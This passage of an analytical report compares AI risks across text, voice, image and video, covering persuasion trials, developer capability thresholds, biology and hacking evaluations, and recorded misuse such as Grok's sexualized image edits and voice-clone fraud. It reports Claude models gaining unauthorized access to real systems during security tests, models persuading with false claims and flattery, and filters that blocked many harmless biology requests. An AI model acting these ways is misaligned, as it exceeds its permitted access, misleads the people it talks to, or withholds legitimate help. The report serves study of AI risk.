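| Tailoring arguments to the individual | 0.4 |

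Tailoring messages to personal details, a common worry about AI persuasion, did very little. Claims that sounded factual did much more. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation went with a gain of about 0.3 points. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate, so the models were partly persuading people with false information. Vargiu and Nai (2025) noted in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in *Nature*, that chatbots were less accurate when arguing for right-wing positions.

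When the researchers had a second model choose the replies of Llama 3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, Llama's persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to about 9. That matched or beat the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger model. A developer therefore cannot keep persuasive AI away from a determined campaign by keeping its best text model on its own servers, and model size is a poor indicator of the danger.

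The next set of trials compared AI with skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on 18,978 written conversations with 6,923 people, who were not told whether their partner was human. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI models moved opinions 4.6 points further. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two studies had a higher estimated effect than the AI average.

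The models' advantage, however, probably came from speed rather than better arguing. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while a model produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers made the models write at human speed and length, the models only tied with debaters who had since received coaching. This is good evidence that AI's advantage in text comes from how much information it can put in front of a reader, so the advantage may not carry over to speech.

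### What happens when the AI speaks

A 294-word reply would take almost two minutes to hear at an ordinary speaking pace of about 150 words a minute. Listeners cannot skim, and most would interrupt long before the end. A spoken AI may therefore be less persuasive than a written one, unless the voice itself adds persuasiveness.

Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, showed that spoken AI can change opinions. They asked 616 British adults to rate, from 0 to 10, whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. Most participants then talked aloud with GPT-4o for up to 12 minutes, while a control group recorded their own views. The researchers told the model to take one position, the opposite position, or no particular stance, but never told it to persuade.

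The model moved people 0.96 points towards the view that feminism had not gone far enough when it was assigned that view, and 0.38 points in the other direction when it was assigned the view that feminism had gone too far. Even without an assigned stance, it moved people 0.37 points towards "not far enough". The largest effect is almost a tenth of the scale, similar to many of the results for text.

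That similarity does not establish whether voice is more or less persuasive than text, because the trials used different topics, instructions and scales. Frantzi and colleagues did not include a written version and describe the evidence comparing voice with text as sparse. Their spoken conversations averaged about 1,300 words over ten minutes, whereas in the trials against debaters the AI alone typically wrote about 1,900 words over 14 minutes.

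The voice was produced the same way for both assigned positions, so the gap between them suggests that the arguments mattered more than the voice. According to another AI model that coded the transcripts, GPT-4o introduced outside evidence in 98% of conversations when it argued that feminism had not gone far enough, and in 88% when it argued the reverse. It engaged with the participant's own reasons in 85% and 52% of conversations, respectively. Flattery was common for both positions but had no detectable link to how far people's opinions moved. It made people feel that the model agreed with them, and they rated the model as more persuasive than its actual effect justified.

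The studies that compare speech with text are too small to settle whether one is more persuasive. In *Future You* (2025), participants talked with an AI version of their future selves through text, a voice or an animated avatar. The three did not differ significantly in persuasion, but the study had only about 92 participants, including a control group. With around 23 people in each group, it could reliably detect only a very large difference, of about 0.8 standard deviations. Detecting an advantage as small as the one Wittenberg and colleagues found for video would require about 1,600 people in each group.

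*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) reports that, in both text and audio, AI persuaded people more than a control conversation did. Only 24 people took part in the audio version, and they could read a transcript during the conversation, so they were not relying on the voice alone.

Other comparisons change more than the modality. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), participants either chatted in writing with an AI or watched a 30-to-60-second video of a person arguing. A difference between these groups could come from the medium, the chance to reply, or the speaker being human, and the experiment cannot separate these causes.

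### OpenAI's ratings for GPT-4o

Before releasing GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI tested how persuasive the model's text and voice were. It rated the persuasion risk of text as medium, barely above the threshold, and that of voice as low. These ratings seem to rank voice as less persuasive than text, although OpenAI restricted voice more tightly.

But the two tests measured different things. For text, OpenAI tested whether GPT-4o's articles and chatbot conversations shifted opinions on political topics more than articles by professional writers did. The AI was no more persuasive overall, but it did better in three of twelve comparisons, which was enough for the medium rating. For voice, more than 3,800 people listened to an audio clip or had a spoken conversation, and the speaker was either the AI or a person. OpenAI then measured their party preference in a hypothetical vote. The AI's clips had 78%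 of the effect of human clips, and its conversations had 65% of the effect of human ones.

GPT-4o's voice may therefore have scored lower only because it was compared with something more persuasive. A live human speaker, unlike a written article, can adapt to the listener. Party preference is also probably harder to shift than a view on one policy. The tests supported OpenAI's conclusion that the voice was less persuasive than a person, but they did not show that speech is safer than text.

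A week later, the effects of the voice had almost disappeared, at 0.8% for conversations and −0.72% for clips. OpenAI gave no margin of error for either figure. OpenAI offered only preset voices because of the risk of fraud and impersonation, so the low persuasion score did not contradict that decision.

OpenAI's rules at the time also set a "Critical" level for persuasion. A model would reach it if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests, according to Kowatek's *OpenAI says its models are more persuasive than 82 percent of Reddit*. No result in these experiments comes close to that. OpenAI dropped the level in 2025, when it decided to handle persuasion through its usage policies instead.

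That decision is defensible because the effects were moderate and tended to fade, and it is hard to say how much persuasion should stop a release. But usage policies restrict how customers use a model without measuring what it can do. In the 2025 trials by Hackenburg and colleagues, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points, compared with 8.6 for the August 2024 version. OpenAI had changed only the later stages of training between the two. This ordinary product update made the model about a third more persuasive, and a company that no longer tests for persuasion could easily miss such a change.

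### From opinions to money

A fraudster has to get the victim to believe a false story, often about who is asking, and then to send money or reveal a password. This doesn't require changing anyone's political views, so even a well-designed experiment on opinions can be a poor guide to fraud.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), by members of Hackenburg's team, found that written conversations with AI had sizable effects on behaviour such as signing petitions and donating money. But the effects on attitudes and on behaviour were not correlated. Conversations packed with information, which work best for changing opinions, were less effective at getting people to act. So even if speech turned out to be worse than text at changing people's minds about policy, it could still be better at getting someone to make a payment.

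Of these trials, the last of the 2026 studies by Hackenburg and colleagues came closest to testing a request for money. Participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children after a written conversation. Compared with a control conversation, professional canvassers raised donations by an average of 6.6 pence, while Claude Opus 4.6 raised them by 21.3 pence. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the same charity for seven years, but the canvassers were used to talking, and writing may not have suited them.

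The result shows that text alone can get people to give away money, without a familiar voice or face. The experiment was far from fraud, though, because the charity was real and people gave from a bonus, not their savings. AI also removes a limit on the number of fraud victims, because a criminal who once had to hire people to write to each target could leave the conversations to a model.

Four and a half months later, the researchers could not detect an effect on a new decision to donate. Fading like this is a serious problem for a political campaign, but it doesn't protect a fraud victim, who has to be persuaded only once.

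Speech and video may help deceivers mainly by making a false story believable. A cloned voice can give the listener evidence that a relative is calling, beyond the bare claim someone could make in a text message. To measure this effect, researchers would have to make the same false request by message and by phone and compare how many people complied. Neither the political trials nor the donation study did this.

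### Repetition, trust and live calls

No modality has yet shown a clear advantage in changing people's minds, though video makes people somewhat more confident that an event really took place. Most of the evidence that AI can persuade people comes from text, partly because researchers have tested it the most. The experiments may miss an advantage of speech or video because they leave out much of how people encounter either one in everyday life.

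These experiments mostly leave out repetition. In the text trials against human persuaders, the effect of AI fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. In the 2025 trials, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after one month. Daily conversations might sustain an effect that would otherwise fade, or people might get used to the arguments and stop responding to them. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports a trial that assigned people to talk with ChatGPT every day for 28 days, in text, in a neutral voice or in an expressive one. That trial was about where people turn for emotional support, but the same design would work for testing how repeated conversations affect political opinions.

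Experimenters also pay participants to watch or read the message. Outside the laboratory, a message has to hold people's attention first, and Wittenberg later investigated whether video's advantage lies there, according to MIT's *Analyzing pathways to persuasion*. This need to hold attention is probably the best reason to doubt that video and text are nearly equal. If ten times as many people watch a clip as would read the article, the clip will change more minds even if it has the same effect on each person. But all video has this advantage, including ordinary footage of a person talking, so generated video adds to the harm only where it makes such clips cheaper or shows things that nobody could film.

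Trust in the sender is a more specific problem for speech. The persuaders in the text trials were strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that AI might not be more persuasive than someone the audience already knows. A voice cloner could let a stranger exploit the audience's trust in that person, since listeners usually accept a clone as the person it copies. A criminal can do much the same in text by taking over a relative's messaging account, but that requires breaking into it, while a voice sample may already be public.

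Researchers have also begun to test live calls. In an experiment reported in Preece's *Gender, Political Persuasion, and Generative AI*, 4,300 people spoke by phone with lifelike AI voices that tried to change their views on a political topic. The voices used the same instructions but sounded either male or female. Overall, the voice's gender made no difference to how persuasive it was, although female voices were less persuasive when they took positions that clashed with stereotypes about women. The experiment did not compare voices with text.

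These were also calm conversations about politics. A scammer who imitates a relative's voice on the phone usually invents an emergency so the victim will pay before checking. An ethics committee is unlikely to let researchers frighten people that badly, so this use of speech, the most worrying one, is among the hardest to test.

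## Tests of help with weapons and hacking

OpenAI dropped its threshold for persuasion in 2025 but kept thresholds for weapons and hacking. These two dangers were also the reason for most of the strictest limits that developers placed on models in 2026. The limits apply to models that write text and code or operate computers. How strongly this suggests that text is the most dangerous modality depends on what the developers test for and how good the tests are.

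### How a capability threshold works

Developers set thresholds by working backwards from a disaster. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then defines the smallest set of abilities the model would need to do so. It tests new models for those abilities. If a model has them, or the company cannot rule them out, it adds safeguards or limits who can use the model.

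Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as a science degree, to make and use a known type of weapon that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare expertise needed to develop a new type of weapon. Anthropic has in mind a team that has millions of dollars and recent PhDs but would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

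At CB-1, Anthropic screens conversations with classifiers (separate programs that detect dangerous requests and answers), exempts some trusted users, pays outsiders to find ways past its defences, and protects the weights from theft. At CB-2, it plans to apply protections at least this strong to a wider range of uses.

Reaching a threshold does not usually stop a release. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. In February 2026, Anthropic separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot promise to follow alone. It argues that if careful companies stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. Anthropic still commits to delaying in some cases, such as when it has a clear lead with a model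 that can automate AI research.

### Which modalities the thresholds cover

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google define their thresholds by what a model can do, not by the form of its output. A music generator could in theory reach a threshold, but only if it could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer.

| Developer | Abilities covered | Could an image, voice or music generator reach a threshold? |
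| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Known and new chemical or biological weapons; sabotage by the AI itself; automated research | Not in any obvious way |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; hacking; AI self-improvement | Not in any obvious way |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; hacking; harmful manipulation; AI research and misalignment | A voice or image model might, through manipulation |

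Anthropic may have had little need to consider other modalities. Its Claude Opus 5, for instance, accepts images but produces only text, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*.

OpenAI's choice was more deliberate. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company tracks a risk if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new, and instantaneous or irremediable". Fake nudes would probably fail the "net new" test, because people made them with older tools. Fraud with cloned voices tends to grow case by case, which gives banks and the police some time to respond. These criteria are a reasonable way to choose which disasters to prepare for, but a harm that fails them can still ruin many lives.

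OpenAI has a separate document for its legal duties in California and the European Union, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers harmful manipulation as well as weapons, hacking and loss of control. But the laws behind it are aimed at the most powerful general-purpose models, so they may not cover a dedicated voice or video generator.

Developers also restrict models over risks for which they have set no threshold. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview because of hacking, although its policy has no threshold for hacking. OpenAI likewise restricts voice cloning through its product rules. Without a threshold for voice or images, developers have not said in advance what test result would make them hold back a voice or image model, but they may still consider these outputs unsafe.

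### A trial with beginners in a laboratory

The largest public test of whether AI helps beginners with risky biology took place in a Massachusetts laboratory in the summer of 2025. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet without AI.

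Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that represented stages of making a virus from its known genetic sequence. They received safety training and a short course on using AI, but no instruction in the laboratory work. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI. The models' safety classifiers were off, so the trial came closer to measuring the models' capabilities than the help ordinary customers could get.

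Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%). The difference is not statistically significant, but this isn't good evidence that AI makes no difference, because the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

Hardly anyone in the trial succeeded, which made it hard to detect an effect of AI. When planning the trial, Hong and colleagues had assumed that about 19% would succeed without AI and 40% with it. At the success rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

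Participants with AI did somewhat better on partial measures. They had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the low completion rates, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A small benefit therefore seems more likely than none, but a very large one looks unlikely for beginners using those models.

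The trial provides little evidence about the worst case. It included no experts, and the newest available models are more than a year ahead of the ones it tested. Participants also had a fully equipped laboratory, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that people may learn manual skills more easily from a demonstration than from written answers. If so, a future model that used live video of a beginner to generate a video of the next step might help more than a model with the same knowledge that only wrote instructions.

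### Tests of hacking

Hacking is easier to test than laboratory skill. For its review of Mythos Preview, Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one index. Most of them tested how well a model could exploit known software flaws. Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of it.

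Some sceptics had said the two models were about equal. Epoch AI explained that some of the comparisons used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos, and that others used benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum.

The evidence on finding new flaws was harder to interpret. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws on record across 21 organizations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Those months coincided with Project Glasswing, but Anthropic had also offered the participants up to $100 million in credits for using the model. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending.

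The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had reportedly already scanned their code with other AI tools. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos was probably better at finding flaws because it raised fewer false alarms and more accurately identified which flaws mattered. This can still help a great deal, since people have to check every report.

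The AI Security Institute, a British government body, reported a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. But the institute could not determine whether Mythos could attack well-defended systems, as Quinn reported on the news site Digit.

Claude models have since accidentally gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems during security tests, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. These incidents show that models can break into real systems as well as practice ones, but not how much this ability would add to what criminals can already do.

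### Anthropic's judgments in September and November

In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on September 22, Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had judged below CB-2 three weeks earlier, and shared several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below that threshold. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biology safeguards it had given Claude Fable 5.

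On November 9, Anthropic reached the same verdict on CB-2 for Claude Mythos 5.2. It had asked people to use the model for two demanding research tasks, one on viruses that infect bacteria and one on rare-earth metals. According to the system card, as quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), 13 of 16 participants in one task and 14 of 16 in the other said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5.

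These figures suggest that the model helped considerably, but they are people's estimates, not a comparison with a group that worked without it. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed CB-2 because no report scored above three out of ten for feasibility and the model still overestimated how new its ideas were. Mowshowitz agreed with the verdict but wanted Anthropic to say what score would have changed it. He also doubted that the method would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

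*Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the evidence on Mythos 5.1, found that Anthropic's case depended heavily on exercises with human participants. Such exercises are more realistic than automated tests but take time to organize. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 within ten weeks.

Anthropic also decides where the threshold lies. In May 2026, it rewrote the definition of CB-2, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. The old definition covered assistance to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", while the new one requires a model to replace a world-leading specialist. Anthropic described the change as a clarification. Two weeks later, it judged that Mythos 5 did not reach CB-2. But it acknowledged in the system card, *Claude Fable 5*, that this judgment was much less clear than for earlier models, and that Mythos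 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. That might have been enough to reach CB-2 under the old definition.

Outsiders disagree more about Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. METR (2026), an independent evaluation group, thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate this research. But Anthropic also considers the threshold reached if AI doubles the pace of progress. Mowshowitz objected to Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not reached it, citing METR's separate estimate that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by about 1.9 times, and possibly by as much as three. When an estimate is this close to the threshold, the decision can depend on how Anthropic measures progress.

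### What happens after the verdict

Anthropic's restrictions depend on the subject and the user. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards for biology and hacking. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and organizations working in biomedical research or security can apply to use it.

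Strict filters also block legitimate work. In August, Anthropic changed Fable 5's filters to block about 85% fewer biology requests because too many of the blocked requests were harmless (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Anthropic continued to block riskier subjects such as virology and toxicology.

A threshold also doesn't protect people if the developer fails to apply the safeguards. That same month, Anthropic disclosed that its biological weapons filters had been off for 11 months, during 133 million exchanges with contractors, according to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026). Contractors are a smaller and better-known group than the public, so the risk was probably lower than it would have been with as many public exchanges. But Anthropic's tests of the model could not have revealed that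 the filters were off.

### Is text the riskiest modality?

The tests give developers a good reason to be careful with their most capable text models, because the harm could be enormous, but they do not show how likely that harm is. If a release adds a yearly chance of between one in a million and one in a thousand of an attack that kills 100,000 people, the expected toll is between 0.1 and 100 deaths a year. A laboratory trial can't narrow that range much, since it does not measure how many people want to carry out such an attack or whether they would be caught.

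There is some evidence that people try to get help with weapons from AI models. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported that Anthropic said in September it had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could support the development of biological weapons. But we can't tell from an attempt whether the model gave them anything they could not have found elsewhere.

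People have already suffered from fake nudes and cloned voices, but developers rarely measure how much a new image or voice model would add to that harm before they release the model.

A developer could adapt Hong and colleagues' design by giving one group a new voice cloner and another group only the tools already available, then asking both to imitate a consenting volunteer. Researchers could compare how long each group took and how many listeners mistook the imitations for the volunteer's real voice. This would cost much less than eight weeks in a laboratory. Until developers run such tests, text will look more dangerous than other modalities partly because developers have examined its dangers more closely.

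Text models also differ greatly in how dangerous they are. In June, Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, would give only limited help to people who could not otherwise develop chemical or biological weapons. In *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz attributed Opus 5's relative weakness in hacking and biology partly to Anthropic's decision to avoid relevant training. Both models write fluently, so their ability to produce text cannot explain why they are less dangerous than Mythos.

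The danger comes from what a model knows and what it can do with a computer. A model can share its knowledge and operate a computer through text, since people write down technical knowledge and control computers with code. A developer can reasonably put its strictest limits on its most knowledgeable text models and agents today, but it would be a mistake to relax those limits because the same model had learned to speak or draw.

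New kinds of output may require additional safeguards. A text filter like the one OpenAI ran over transcripts of GPT-4o's speech would miss dangerous advice in a diagram or a silent video.

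## Recorded misuse and crime by modality

Pre-release tests measure what a model could do. After release, police forces, charities, journalists and developers record some of the ways people misuse it. Most capability thresholds leave out pictures and voices, but many of the recorded misuses involve them. Comparing modalities is difficult because organizations record different harms, and few know how often people use the same tools harmlessly.

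### Counts of reported cases

Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024) made the most direct comparison in *Generative AI Misuse*. The team, mostly from Google, collected 191 cases of deliberate misuse from media reports published between January 2023 and March 2024 and recorded the tactics and type of output in each. A case could involve several tactics, so the table counts uses of a tactic, not cases.

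| Modality | Times recorded | Share | Most common tactics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Image | 86 | 33% | Fake personas (17), fabricated evidence (16) |
| Text | 78 | 30% | Mass-producing content (24), fake personas (18) |
| Audio | 51 | 20% | Impersonating a real person (28) |
| Video | 43 | 17% | Impersonating a real person (21), intimate imagery of adults (11) |

Images appear in only slightly more entries than text, and the modalities differ much more in the kinds of misuse than in their totals. Audio and video account for 49 of the 56 impersonations, and images and video for 31 of the 34 entries involving sexual material. People who made intimate imagery of adults did so slightly more often for money (11) than to harass someone (8). Few of the cases required much technical skill.

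Marchal and colleagues' search method may have lowered their count for audio. Their search terms named several chatbots and image generators, and OpenAI's video model Sora, but no voice or music product. A story about a cloned voice would have matched only if it used a general term such as "deepfake". They also ran a tool that scanned social media and news sites, which may have found some of the stories the search terms missed.

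The count for text leaves out some serious cases for a different reason. Marchal and colleagues excluded harm that nobody intended, so they would not have counted a case where a chatbot gave dangerous advice to a troubled user.

Newer counts are larger but less useful for comparing modalities. Stanford University's AI Index, using the AI Incident Database, reported 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than the year before. This total includes failures of systems that don't generate content, such as driverless cars. In their 2026 review, Bengio and colleagues found good documentation of individual scams, blackmail attempts and fake nudes, but only limited data on how common or severe such cases are. Music hardly appears in any of these records, apart from streaming fraud, in which people use automated plays to collect royalties on generated songs.

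### Sexual images of adults and children

Women and girls are the main targets of sexual deepfakes. One study found that 19 out of 20 popular "nudify" apps specialized in undressing women, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. Nobody regularly counts intimate images of adults. The best continuous figures are for child sexual abuse material, which the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, finds and works to remove.

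The IWF identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, 14% more than the year before, according to its *'Dangerous' AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). The number of reports that contained such material rose by 154% in the same year, from 193 to 491, according to the IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). The two increases differ so much because one report can cover a single picture or hundreds.

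The material also shifted from still images to video. The IWF found 13 AI-generated videos in 2024 and more than 3,400 in 2025. Because the total rose by just 14%, the number of still images must have fallen by about a third.

Still images have since increased again. *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (bdnews24, 2026) reports that the IWF assessed 6,310 in that period, mostly of girls. That was 40% more than the 4,512 that *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) gives for all of 2025. The increase is alarming, but 2025 was a low year. The half-year figure is still below the roughly 7,000 found in all of 2024, although the 2026 total will probably exceed that.

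Video may deserve more caution than these totals suggest. Of the 3,443 AI-generated videos that the IWF analysed in 2025, 65% showed the most severe category of abuse under British law, compared with 43% of videos made without AI (Jacques, 2026, *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online*). An offender with a model can choose what to depict. The surge in videos also came just after Tencent and Alibaba published the weights of capable video models. The timing is consistent with open weights having made the videos possible, but the IWF's counts do not identify the models people used.

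In 2025 the IWF confirmed more than 300,000 reports of child sexual abuse material, fewer than one in 500 of which contained realistic AI-generated content. That share could grow quickly, and its small size doesn't lessen the harm to a child whose face appears in the images.

In the first half of 2026, children made 420 reports to a British removal service about nude or sexual images of themselves that they believed someone had faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* cautions that some of these images may have been made with ordinary editing software.

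American figures are much larger but can be misleading. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children received more than a million AI-related reports in 2025. Bloomberg found that the great majority came from Amazon, which had detected abuse material in data it was collecting to train models. Those reports concern material people had put on the web, not material a model had generated.

### Grok's image editing on X

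The best-measured misuse of any image model involved xAI's chatbot Grok and took place over 11 days. Grok publicly answers requests that users post on the social network X. On December 29, 2025, X launched a feature that let users ask Grok to edit pictures. Many asked it to undress women and children in real photographs, put them in bikinis or pose them sexually.

Interest surged on December 31, after Elon Musk, who controls both companies, shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Between that day and January 8, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days, according to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times investigation. The people pictured included actresses, influencers and ordinary X users.

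Three groups counted the images separately. The New York Times used one AI model to find pictures of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then had people check a selection. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaigning research group, took a random sample and used AI to help sort it. A third count, by the research group AI Forensics and reported by Computer Weekly, covered the days just before and after the feature's launch.

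| Who counted | Material examined | What counted | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York Times | 525,000 images, January 1–7 | Sexualized images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million of 4.4 million |
| CCDH | 20,000 images, December 29–January 8 | Sexual poses, revealing clothes or sexual fluids, for anyone | 65%, or about 3 million of 4.6 million |
| AI Forensics | Images from 50,000 posts mentioning Grok, December 25–January 1 | People in "minimal attire" | 53% |

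The counts agree fairly well, given how much the definitions differ. But the CCDH included images of people in swimwear and, according to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*, did not assess whether people had consented to the edits, so three million is not the number of victims. Even if nine in ten of the images were harmless, 300,000 would remain. By comparison, one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023, though those were generally more explicit than a picture of someone in a bikini.

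The estimate for children is less certain. The CCDH found 101 sexualized images of children in its sample and estimated that Grok had made about 23,000 in total. Because the sample contained so few, the true number could be from about 19,000 to 28,000 through chance alone. The 23,000 figure is the middle of the estimate, not a minimum, and the CCDH did not use a legal definition of abuse material. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) therefore goes further than the CCDH's findings when it describes at least 23,000 images as child sexual abuse material.

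On January 8, or January 9 by some accounts, X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of pictures. On January 14, X announced that the account would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for paying users, according to the Scottish magazine Holyrood. X also began blocking such images in places where they were illegal, as the law firm RPC reported in *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images*.

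These restrictions had gaps. Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account now ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions did not apply to Grok's app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private. As of January 15, 29 of the 101 images of children in the CCDH's sample were still publicly accessible on X. Reuters later found that Grok would still sexualize people in photographs, even when the user said those people had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

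Governments in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States opened investigations. Ofcom, the British regulator, began its formal inquiry on January 12, two days before X's broadest restriction. In *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission announced on January 26 that it would examine whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks before adding Grok's features in the EU.

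Regulators moved much more slowly than users had. In October, Ofcom began deciding whether X had broken the law, but it must issue a provisional decision and let the company respond before it can reach a final one. In December, as an EU ban on nudification tools took effect, Vergnolle was still describing the Commission's case as a test of whether Europe could enforce its existing rules.

Grok was a hosted service, so xAI could have filtered these requests from the first day. In the invitation-only preview of DALL-E 2, OpenAI flagged fewer than 0.05% of downloaded or shared images. The CCDH's 65% for Grok is more than a thousand times higher, though the two figures use different definitions. Both products made still images, so the developer's rules and choice of users evidently mattered far more than the modality.

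### Cloned voices and hoax calls

People harmed by generated voices have often never used a speech generator. Victims of swatting calls, for example, may suffer injury, distress or property damage. Hutiri and colleagues argue that speech generators let callers make swatting calls more often, and that enough of these hoaxes could overload the police or send them to the wrong place. In five other incidents they analysed, companies or individuals exploited someone's voice commercially without permission.

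In 2023, the news site Motherboard reported that an account on Telegram was selling swatting calls in a synthetic voice for as little as $50. A Californian teenager whom journalists linked to the account later admitted making more than 375 hoax calls. Police usually classify such calls by the threat, not by how the caller produced the voice, so nobody knows what share of them use generated speech.

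The best-known political case of voice cloning came two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, when voters received calls in which a clone of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote. State officials estimated that 5,000 to 25,000 calls went out. A political consultant admitted commissioning the recording and said he had wanted to draw attention to the dangers of AI. Biden won the primary easily, and there is no sign that the calls changed the result.

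Investigators had an easier task in this case because the voice belonged to the president, who could deny having recorded the message, and because many people received the same recording. A scammer who imitates someone's grandson may make one call that nobody records. The victim may never find out whether the voice was a clone, a human imitator or a stranger on a bad line. Criminals used both non-AI methods before voice cloning existed.

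Official fraud figures seldom show whether scammers used AI. The US Federal Trade Commission recorded almost $3 billion in reported losses to impostors in 2024. It sorts complaints by how the scammer made contact, such as by phone, text message or email, but not by whether the scammer used AI. Europol, the European police agency, warned about voice cloning and deepfakes in its 2025 assessment of organized crime but did not count cases.

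The FBI's report on internet crime in 2025 counted about 22,000 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of around $890 million. They made up roughly 2% of all complaints and 4% of losses. The true share could be higher, because victims can mention AI only if they notice it, though some may also blame AI when an impostor didn't use it. The total combines text, pictures, voices and video, so it doesn't show how much money people lost to cloned voices.

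Video fraud has produced some very large individual losses. Marchal and colleagues include the case of a finance worker who transferred $25 million after a video call with AI-generated versions of several coworkers. Fake advertisements reach far more people. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission said that users in the EU had seen millions of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, with billions of views in total. Some of these advertisements used AI-generated public figures to promote investments, but the Commission did not say how many.

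These records show that criminals use cloned voices and faces to steal money, but they can't be used to estimate precisely how much of the world's fraud is due to voice cloning or how much smaller the losses would be without it.

### Scams, propaganda and hacking with text

Outsiders have difficulty recognizing misuse of text models because a fraudulent email written by a model looks much like one written by a person. Most of the evidence comes from developers, who can read what customers ask their hosted models to do. OpenAI and Anthropic publish periodic reports on accounts they have closed.

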